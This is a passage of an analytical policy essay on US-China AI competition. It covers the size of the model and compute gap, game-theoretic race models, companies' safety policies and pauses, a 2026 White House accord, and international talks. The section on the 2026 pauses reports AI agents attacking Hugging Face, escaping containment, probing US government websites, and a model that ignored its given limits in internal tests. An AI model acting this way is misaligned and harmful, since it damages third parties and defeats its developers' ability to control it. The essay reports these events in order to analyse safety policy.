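In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models reached the same level 7 months later on average, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models were 4 to 8 months behind closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so the two estimates roughly agree.

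In September 2025, CAISI, the U.S. Commerce Department's AI testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The department used the results to promote American AI, but they are consistent with the other results.

All these comparisons were about a year old by December 2026, and AI had begun to speed up its own development during that year, so the gap may have changed. If the seven-month average still held, the best Chinese models in December would match the best American models from May. The true lead could be longer, because American companies keep some of their strongest models private and a model trained by distillation may do better on tests than in ordinary work. Still, seven months is well short of the extra year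 or two Amodei wants for safety research.

S.Res. 490 claims that American companies "produce 43 to 120 times more computing power" than Chinese ones. It gives no source or method for this range, but it also says that Chinese chipmakers would produce no more than 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, which allows a rough check. By published specifications, Nvidia's B200 performs about three times as many operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 910C. To reach 43 times the output of 200,000 Huawei chips, American companies would have to sell the equivalent of about 2.9 million B200s a year, and to reach 120 times, 8 million. The resolution says that they sell "millions", so the low estimate is believable and the upper one looks inflated.

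The result also depends heavily on the Chinese figure. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 licences, assumed even higher Chinese production but put Huawei's total computing power for 2025 at only about 5 percent of Nvidia's.

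But producing chips is different from having them. American companies sell chips worldwide, and Chinese developers have bought, rented and smuggled many of them. Epoch's researchers counted large AI computing clusters in March 2025 and found about 75 percent of their total performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. This estimate is also rough, because the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity and Chinese owners have reasons to hide their clusters.

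| What is compared | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Chip output in 2025, according to S.Res. 490 | 43 to 120 times |
| The same, if China made 300,000 chips | 29 to 80 times |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's in 2025, according to McGuire | About 20 times |
| Large AI clusters in each country in March 2025, according to Epoch | About 5 times |

The sponsors argue that China couldn't replace American chips if it lost access to them, and their figure suits that argument. But it is misleading as a measure of how far ahead American AI is. The compute each country's developers can use is more relevant, and by that measure the American advantage was probably closer to five or ten times.

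### Whether anybody can win

A fivefold advantage in compute had produced a lead of only about seven months in models. The law professors Arbel and Tokson think this is because knowledge about AI leaks out, and because a leader who speeds up often makes the follower speed up too.

Their best example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the first major model to improve its answers by working through a problem at length before replying. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked and where to put their effort. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that the American advantage had depended largely on chips and money before o1, and that a breakthrough in method made it easier for Chinese researchers to compete.

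Arbel and Tokson also reject the comparison with the space race. Military AI, they argue, has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon, only a growing stock of dangerous abilities. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, wrecking the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. If politicians mean this by winning, Arbel and Tokson want them to say so.

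Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines, where leaders have stayed ahead because the work needs huge factories and skills that people learn only on the job. They expect AI models to spread faster, since ideas leave a company through papers, customer access and departing employees. Their examples suggest that a lasting American lead would be in chips rather than models, which is roughly what supporters of export controls believe.

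The harder case for Arbel and Tokson is an AI that improves itself. If its progress compounds, a follower seven months behind might never catch up. They reply that returns usually diminish. Each further gain in a model's performance has so far taken a multiple of the previous amount of compute, and an AI researcher would still have to wait for chips and electricity. They support this by writing, wrongly, that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. China added about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of the American total, which still supports their point about electricity. It doesn't settle whether progress will compound, and nobody has yet seen an AI system do research without people.

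Other writers disagree on the same question. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the advantage of being first to AGI is so large that it turns a stalemate into a "sprint". In another Lowy Institute article, a different writer expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, as the Soviet Union followed the United States with the atomic bomb. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026), who founded the research group AI Impacts, accepts that companies are going as fast as they can, but argues that speed may not be good even for whoever gets there first.

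### Ding's case for spreading technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a different reason to doubt that the first to invent will win. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the big gains that changed which country was strongest in past industrial revolutions came from general-purpose technologies, which improve work in almost every industry. In his account, those gains take decades and go to the country that spreads the technology most widely through its own economy. The more common explanation is that a country gets ahead by inventing something first, dominating the new industry and collecting the profits while its lead lasts.

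He tests this on three cases:

- In the first industrial revolution, Britain pulled ahead because it had many mechanics who could put iron machinery to use across industries. Its famous lead in cotton mattered less.
- In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest economy. American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, with the help of a broad system for training mechanical engineers.
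- In the 1980s Japan looked set to overtake America because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. America stayed ahead, in Ding's account because it trained far more people to use computers in ordinary businesses.

In each case the winner had many competent engineers, which mattered more than having a few brilliant inventors. For AI, this would mean judging American policy by how many hospitals, factories and small firms use the technology well. Washington would pay more attention to community colleges, technical training and help for ordinary companies, and less to whether a Chinese model is four or eight months behind. The House's 2020 resolution, which covered education and retraining, comes closer to this approach than S.Res. 490.

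The American AI Exports Program and Ding's policy are both about spreading AI, but the program measures success by what foreigners buy, while Ding is interested in productivity at home. America could supply the whole world with chips and still use AI badly in its own economy.

Ding's theory makes AI Plus look more serious than critics of the race tend to suggest. They cite China's interest in adoption as evidence that it isn't racing, but if Ding is right, adoption decides national power, and China has deliberately chosen to compete on it. He has also argued that China is much worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it, which would explain why its government wants to speed up adoption.

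The main objection is that Ding's three cases may be a poor guide to AI. People had to install steam engines and computers and learn to use them. A sufficiently capable AI could do some of that work itself, so adoption might take years instead of decades. The dominance doctrine also concerns military power, which a country could gain from a few very advanced systems before most of its economy had changed. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) agrees with Ding that AI is more like electricity than a weapon, but predicts many AI arms races. A country can also pursue both advanced systems and wide adoption, though money and officials' attention are limited.

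### Who gains from the story

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The article collects cases in which companies seem to have tried:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
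- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors while testifying on Facebook's misuse of personal data.
- In its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data.
- Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
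- Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing "Situational Awareness". It reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

These cases show that the argument is useful to companies and that some of them have exaggerated it. Altman's case is the most damaging because he made a factual claim about China that officials could not support. But a company's motive for making the argument is not evidence that the argument is false.

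The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Nvidia cites it to oppose export controls and Anthropic cites it to support them, so no single industry agenda lies behind the framing. Government officials had their own reasons to adopt it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the literature and traces the framing largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security because it has military uses.

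The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which its article describes as one of the foundations that shaped Biden's China policy. The article is somewhat more credible because it criticises Transformer's own funder.

### How belief could start a race

The fourth claim relies on a mechanism that scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. One country takes steps it considers defensive. Another sees them as a threat and responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right. Arbel and Tokson argue that race rhetoric can start this cycle where none existed. Rendall and colleagues think China isn't racing now but may feel forced to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

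There is little direct evidence for this. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things harder for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes the process the critics fear.

Export controls should be a better test because they are actions, not just words. After Washington restricted advanced chips in October 2022, Chinese leaders put more emphasis on making their own. But S.Res. 490 dates China's huge investments in chips from 2014, eight years before the restrictions. American policy probably strengthened a campaign that Beijing had already begun, but the size of the effect is unknown.

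The Cold War "missile gap" is a clearer example. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The United States expanded its own force anyway, and a large Soviet build-up followed. Historians disagree about how far the American expansion caused the Soviet one, but the supposed gap helped to justify American spending on missiles when the United States was already ahead.

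### Rivalry without a race

The missile gap also supports the critics' opponents. The claim was false and useful to the people who made it, but the Soviet Union was still a dangerous rival with nuclear weapons. Likewise, China could be a serious competitor in AI even if every American executive who says so wants a subsidy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept in The Wire China that competition between the two countries is inevitable for now. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the contest over AGI will intensify as part of the two countries' wider rivalry.

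Defenders of a strong policy can add that intentions change faster than capabilities. China's leaders may not believe in AGI today, but they could change their minds after one impressive demonstration, perhaps an American one. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a government that waited for proof that China was racing might act too late. Rendall and colleagues worry instead that America could prepare so visibly for a race that it persuades China to join.

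Much of American policy doesn't depend on whether AI is a race. A government that saw China as an ordinary military rival would still guard its best models against theft and might well restrict the chips it sells. Arbel and Tokson themselves call an American lead "worth having" and suggest that it could come from chip design, data centres and power. They object to treating the lead as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines or cars. But claims that any delay would be fatal, like Johnson's about regulation, do depend on there being a race with a finish line that China is close to reaching.

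Both sides could agree on some warning signs. If Beijing pooled the country's chips in one project, or Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their models and methods, it would be hard to deny that China was racing for AGI. Spotting such a change early would take people who follow Chinese policy closely. Matt Sheehan, who studies it at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that his greatest worry about the race story is that officials who rely on it will have an increasingly unrealistic picture of what China wants.

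## Whether racing reduces safety effort

People who want an American lead for the sake of safety and people who reject the race framing both fear that developers take less care when they think they might lose. If they are right, a race is dangerous whether or not it has a finish line, and American companies could race each other in this way without China. Safety effort is the money a developer or government spends, the staff and computing power it uses, and the delay it accepts to make AI systems less dangerous. Theorists have studied since at least 2013 when competition should reduce that effort. AI companies' safety decisions in 2026 give some idea of whether it does.

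### The race model

The best-known model appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c minus s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

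Teams may also care who wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − d. Its chance of a safe success, and so its expected gain, would then be about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where 1 − e is the value it places on a safe success by the leader. The two payoffs are equal when s = d/e. Up to that level, the leader can take precautions without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. The leader therefore chooses d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more, and the probability of disaster is one minus the level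 it chooses.

| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

Doubling the lead reduces the risk from 80 to 60 percent. Keeping the small lead but reducing enmity to 0.4 reduces it to 50 percent. Amodei and others who want a longer American lead can cite the first comparison, and people who would rather improve relations with China can cite the second.

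The two remedies may also work against each other. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, and export controls double both, the safety level stays at 0.5 despite the longer lead. The relevant enmity is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader. An American leader could therefore be more cautious if its rival minded an American victory less.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. They considered two teams with maximum enmity, each equally likely to have a capability anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, including its own, the risk is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk averages 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions sharply. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent without this knowledge and 83 percent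 with it.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the first AI settles the contest, that every precaution slows a team down, and that only the winner's precautions matter. It also assumes that all teams have the same enmity and that each team chooses its safety level once and can't change it after seeing what the others do. In reality, some safety work helps a company compete, since customers don't want to buy an AI agent that deletes their files. Nobody can measure d or e for real developers, so the percentages are useful only for showing which way the risk moves when the lead or the enmity changes, not as forecasts.

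### When developers can respond to each other

The results change if developers can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a stop to full speed. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at its own steady pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

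Whether the firms race depends on how large that risk is. In one example, safety knowledge advances at half the firms' full speed, and a firm's own progress affects its profits twice as strongly as its rival's does. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms race. Above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is, meaning the leader can do best by waiting for safety knowledge to catch up. Between 0.5 and 1, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

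At a rate of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but the leader can't bring about that outcome on its own. If it slows down and its rival never does, it earns slightly less than if it had kept racing, 0.3396 against 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit.

In this model, greater danger can make profit-seeking firms more careful without government intervention. Faster safety research has a similar effect. If safety knowledge advanced at nine-tenths of full speed, the two thresholds in the example would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger would be enough to make firms show restraint.

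These results don't guarantee restraint, even when the danger is high. If the leader is already far ahead of what anyone knows how to make safe, it would give up too much by waiting for safety knowledge to catch up, so it keeps racing. The model also leaves out the disagreement among real executives about the size of the risk. An executive who thinks disaster is unlikely will race, even if the risk is actually high.

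Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues, who found ignorance safer because the teams in their model could not use information to detect and respond to cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts in the middle range of risk only if firms find out about each other's new models quickly, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build up a large lead.

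*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which players race however large the catastrophe would be. A disaster would hurt both players whoever caused it, so its size doesn't affect either player's choice between going first and going second. That reasoning fits a developer who is sure that somebody will go ahead anyway. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) is more hopeful. When the risk is high enough relative to profits, its firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do. Whether racing reduces safety effort therefore depends a good deal on whether developers expect restraint from each other.

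A race could also reduce safety without anyone cutting a safety budget. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that faster development gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability, so they make less progress on safety before the next level arrives. However, the economist Li Gan notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that slowing down also means spending longer with each dangerous system, so delay would only add to the risk if safety researchers learned nothing in the meantime.

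### An experiment with human players

Models assume that people calculate, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in an experiment. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it added to the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. That risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

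Before the experiment, the two researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60 percent.

Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one, which raised the odds by roughly 80 to 90 percent in the fullest analyses. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The paper's title refers to this second finding, but the evidence for it was weaker, as it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

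Every player had an opponent, so the experiment can't show whether people take less care when they compete than when they work alone. It suggests that once they compete, they react more to each other than to the size of the danger. That fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the outcome depends on expectations. It gives less support to the hope that greater danger will lead to restraint, although the players risked only their own winnings, not a disaster for both.

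### What companies have promised

A change in Anthropic's policy is the clearest evidence that companies trade safety for speed. In 2023 the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, replacing that pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

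The new rule resembles the formula in the race model because Anthropic's caution now depends on how far ahead it is. The rule is good evidence of how Anthropic thinks a company can behave under competition, but weaker evidence that safety effort fell, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise once it became expensive. A company may also prefer to blame its rivals for a decision it would have made anyway for revenue.

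OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of its main safety policy, the company says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

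Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. If OpenAI applied the conditions honestly, they would prevent it from simply copying a careless rival, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. If several companies had such a clause, each would have a reason to watch for the others' lapses, and one careless release could lead all of them to relax their standards, even if each stayed a little more careful than the one before it.

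According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which carried out this policy and assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, a reorganisation doesn't show how much safety work the company does or whether competition caused the change.

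### The pauses of 2026

Later that summer OpenAI accepted delays that don't seem to fit a simple account of racing. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

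OpenAI said on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Much of its research on Astra and cybersecurity also had to wait until it met a tougher security standard. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

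Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring also added about 20 percent to the compute it needed on an ongoing basis. That is a lot for a company short of chips to give up, and a rival that skipped the monitoring could do more with the same hardware.

Other pauses followed. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after finding that its agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

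These decisions caused delays and probably cost money, so they are better evidence than promises. They show that companies sometimes slow down despite competition. They also fit Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that firms become more careful as they perceive more danger.

These events don't show that competition has no effect on safety. Without competitors, OpenAI might have built better containment before the agents escaped, or paused for longer afterwards. The August pause was short and came after a serious incident. Anthropic was dealing with similar incidents, which made it easier for OpenAI to slow down at the same time. Shelving a model doesn't prove unusual concern for the public either, because an agent that ignores its limits is also a bad product. Even while OpenAI was slowing down, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly to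 prepare for similar systems being built elsewhere.

### Which rival matters

Most of these decisions concern rivalry between companies. OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer" and doesn't mention any country. Politicians who talk about the race mean a race with China, and rivalry between countries can affect safety differently from rivalry between companies.

The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* can show how a domestic rival could limit a company's safety level more than a Chinese one. Suppose an American company leads an American rival with an enmity of 0.5 by 0.1, and a Chinese rival with an enmity of 1 by 0.4. (Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the reasoning also works when enmities differ.) To keep the American rival from undercutting it, the leader must hold its safety level at or below 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the Chinese company were its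 only rival, the leader could choose a level of 0.4. With both rivals, it has to choose the lower figure, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent.

If America doubled its lead over China to 0.8, the risk would stay at 80 percent, because the leading company's nearest rival is American. If the two American companies agreed not to undercut each other, the risk would fall to 60 percent with no change in the lead over China. On these numbers, a national lead helps safety only after American companies stop racing each other. Epoch AI's comparison of models suggests that, in practice too, the leading company's nearest competitor has usually been American.

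Gan reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model that includes no foreign country. In the model, three companies go through a "takeoff", in which AI advances from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the companies compete, they put half of their compute into research on more capable models and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

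On average, Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap in risk to the hope of winning commercial leadership. The rest arises because a catastrophe would hurt all three companies, so each counts only part of the danger it creates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the share due to commercial competition would drop to 44 percent.

If one company followed the safer rule alone, its rivals would slow down a little, cutting the share of compute they devote to research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if every company followed the rule. This supports Anthropic's claim that pausing alone achieves less than pausing together, but suggests that pausing alone still does some good.

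Gan took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies devote half of their compute to research, and then calculated how strong commercial competition would have to be to explain that share. The model can show how much harm rivalry between companies might do under those assumptions, even without competition from China, but it can't show how much harm that rivalry is doing.

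Rivalry between nations affects safety effort mainly through governments, which decide whether to impose rules that bind every company. Such rules would be the surest way to stop American developers from undercutting each other on safety. When Johnson and Trump cite China as a reason not to regulate, they make these rules harder to adopt. How much harder is difficult to judge, since many Republicans would oppose new regulation even if China had no AI industry.

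In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI developers use talk of an arms race to justify weaker safety standards for military systems than engineers have long applied elsewhere. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. During the Cold War, Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He also thought that elected governments should decide how much risk was acceptable and that engineers should only measure it.

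Starr's example suggests that a country can set strict safety standards while competing with a dangerous rival, but his limits were for power stations. The plants that made plutonium for American bombs were more directly involved in the arms race, and one of them, at Hanford in Washington State, left contamination that the government is still cleaning up. The comparison supports Khlaaf and Myers West's worry that standards weaken most in the programmes a government considers essential to winning.

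The country behind in the race may take the greatest risks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated control of nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The race model omits this danger because it includes only disasters caused by the winner's carelessness.

### What the government spends

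The US government pays for little of the country's work on AI safety. In the spending law for fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Britain, which few people expect to win the race, had committed £100 million to its own equivalent the year before.

The government has committed more money to promoting AI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, using the Energy Department's supercomputers and data. In his order, he described America as "in a race for global technology dominance" and compared the mission to the Manhattan Project. In December the department announced more than $320 million in investments to support it.

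The budgets don't establish that racing has crowded out safety. Congress set the $10 million figure while Biden was president, when the government talked much more about safety and less about dominance. The Genesis Mission also funds the use of AI in fields such as fusion and materials science, so it is not simply the opposite of testing models for dangerous abilities. The comparison shows what the government values, but not whether it would spend more on testing if it felt less threatened by China.

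The race has had a more visible effect on CAISI's work. When the Commerce Department renamed the body in June 2025, Lutnick told it to test for national security risks, but also to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its evaluation of DeepSeek that September was one result. CAISI still does safety work, but the time its experts spend comparing Chinese models with American ones leaves them less time to look for dangers in the American ones.

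Cuts to research grants can reduce safety research, but a wish to spend less and the administration's quarrel with universities are more likely causes of the cuts than competition with China. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research in computing, ended more than 1,500 grants in spring 2025, mostly for work on diversity and misinformation. Trump also asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half, but Congress largely refused. A government that cared only about winning the race would have protected the agency, because universities train the people AI companies hire.

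### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company is to set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
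2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't oblige companies to publish what their auditors find, and it sets no limit on how fast they develop new models. The signatories say only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

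The accord could still ease the trade-off between safety and speed. If only one company pays for audits, it falls behind a little, but if the leading American developers all pay for them, none loses ground to the others. Separate promises of the kind Anthropic withdrew lack this advantage. It lasts only as long as each company believes the others are complying, and without published results or penalties, a company could quietly do less than it had agreed. No Chinese developer signed, so people who worry mainly about China have no reason to think the accord lets American companies be more cautious without losing ground to Chinese ones.

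In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. He estimates that raising safety work's share of every company's compute from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond by raising capability research's share from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

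The model probably exaggerates this response. Its companies gain nothing from serving customers, so they can take all the extra compute from that work without losing anything. Real companies would have to give up revenue they need. But the basic point doesn't depend on the exact figures, since an audit can make a company more careful without changing what it gains by finishing first.

A limit on speed would be harder to agree on because, as Amodei acknowledged, antitrust law may forbid it. Gan notes that even the accord's meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. The FRONTIER Act would not set a general limit on speed.

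## Whether seeking dominance blocks international cooperation

Limiting how fast American companies develop AI would leave Chinese companies free to continue at full speed, so most people who want such a limit also want an agreement with China. They disagree about whether a country can reach one while openly seeking dominance.

Critics of the race framing predict that seeking dominance will block international cooperation. Once a government announces that it means to dominate, its rivals have reason to treat any limit it proposes as a trick to hold them back, and its own politicians will treat any limit as surrender.

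Defenders of seeking American dominance in AI expect rivals to bargain only with a strong counterpart. In May 2026, while Trump was visiting Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China wanted to discuss AI guardrails because America was ahead, and he doubted there would be talks if China were leading (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

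If the critics are right, cooperation should have shrunk since January 2025 and China should have been reluctant to talk, whereas if the defenders are right, China should have agreed to talk because it was behind.

### Summits, the UN and the testing institutes

In November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of frontier AI. The Trump administration broke with this approach at its first AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, by refusing to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that about sixty countries, including China, signed. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". A country can evidently reject such a statement without seeking dominance, since Britain also refused, complaining that the text was too vague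 about governance and included too little on national security.

The United States did sign the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China and more than eighty other countries. The declaration's commitments were voluntary. At the same summit Kratsios repeated that the administration rejected global governance of AI. A few days earlier the UN General Assembly had approved a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The administration seems willing to sign nonbinding texts, but it opposes bodies that might eventually place obligations on it.

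The United States also stayed in the international network of AI safety institutes, which the Biden administration had launched in San Francisco in November 2024 to connect the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as CAISI's does, and suggests a technical group that compares ways of measuring models. That work is still useful, and the members had already run joint tests, including one of how AI agents behave in different languages. But a network focused on measurement is less likely to tell governments what to do about a dangerous result. The network offers no evidence about how rivals behave, because China has never belonged to it. It does suggest that allies will adjust their plans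 to keep Washington involved, as they also did in the Technology Prosperity Deals.

Most of this record fits the critics' argument, but the pursuit of dominance may not be the cause. Trump has also withdrawn the United States from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, neither of which involves a race against another country. An administration this suspicious of international bodies would probably have opposed a UN panel on AI even if China had no AI industry.

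### China's proposals and objections

At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published "Winning the Race", Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, tentatively based in the city. He warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

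American policy probably makes these offers more attractive to countries that want a say in the rules. It didn't cause them, since Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, when Biden was president. The offers also suit China because the United States would have less influence in a body where every country has a vote, and a Shanghai headquarters would give Chinese officials an advantage in running it.

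Chinese leaders ask for human control of AI, which is different from asking for a slowdown. The 2023 initiative says all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others. By that standard, China would have to reject a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead, which is roughly what Amodei proposes. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, makes a similar point about Trump's policy. He told the state newspaper Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

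Beijing has objected more bluntly to chip limits. After the Commerce Department filed its rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and would take countermeasures if the United States went ahead, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Chinese commentators tell Asia Times that such curbs only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. A government that believed this would have less reason to fight the curbs, though it might still object if they hurt China before the benefits arrived.

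### How the talks began

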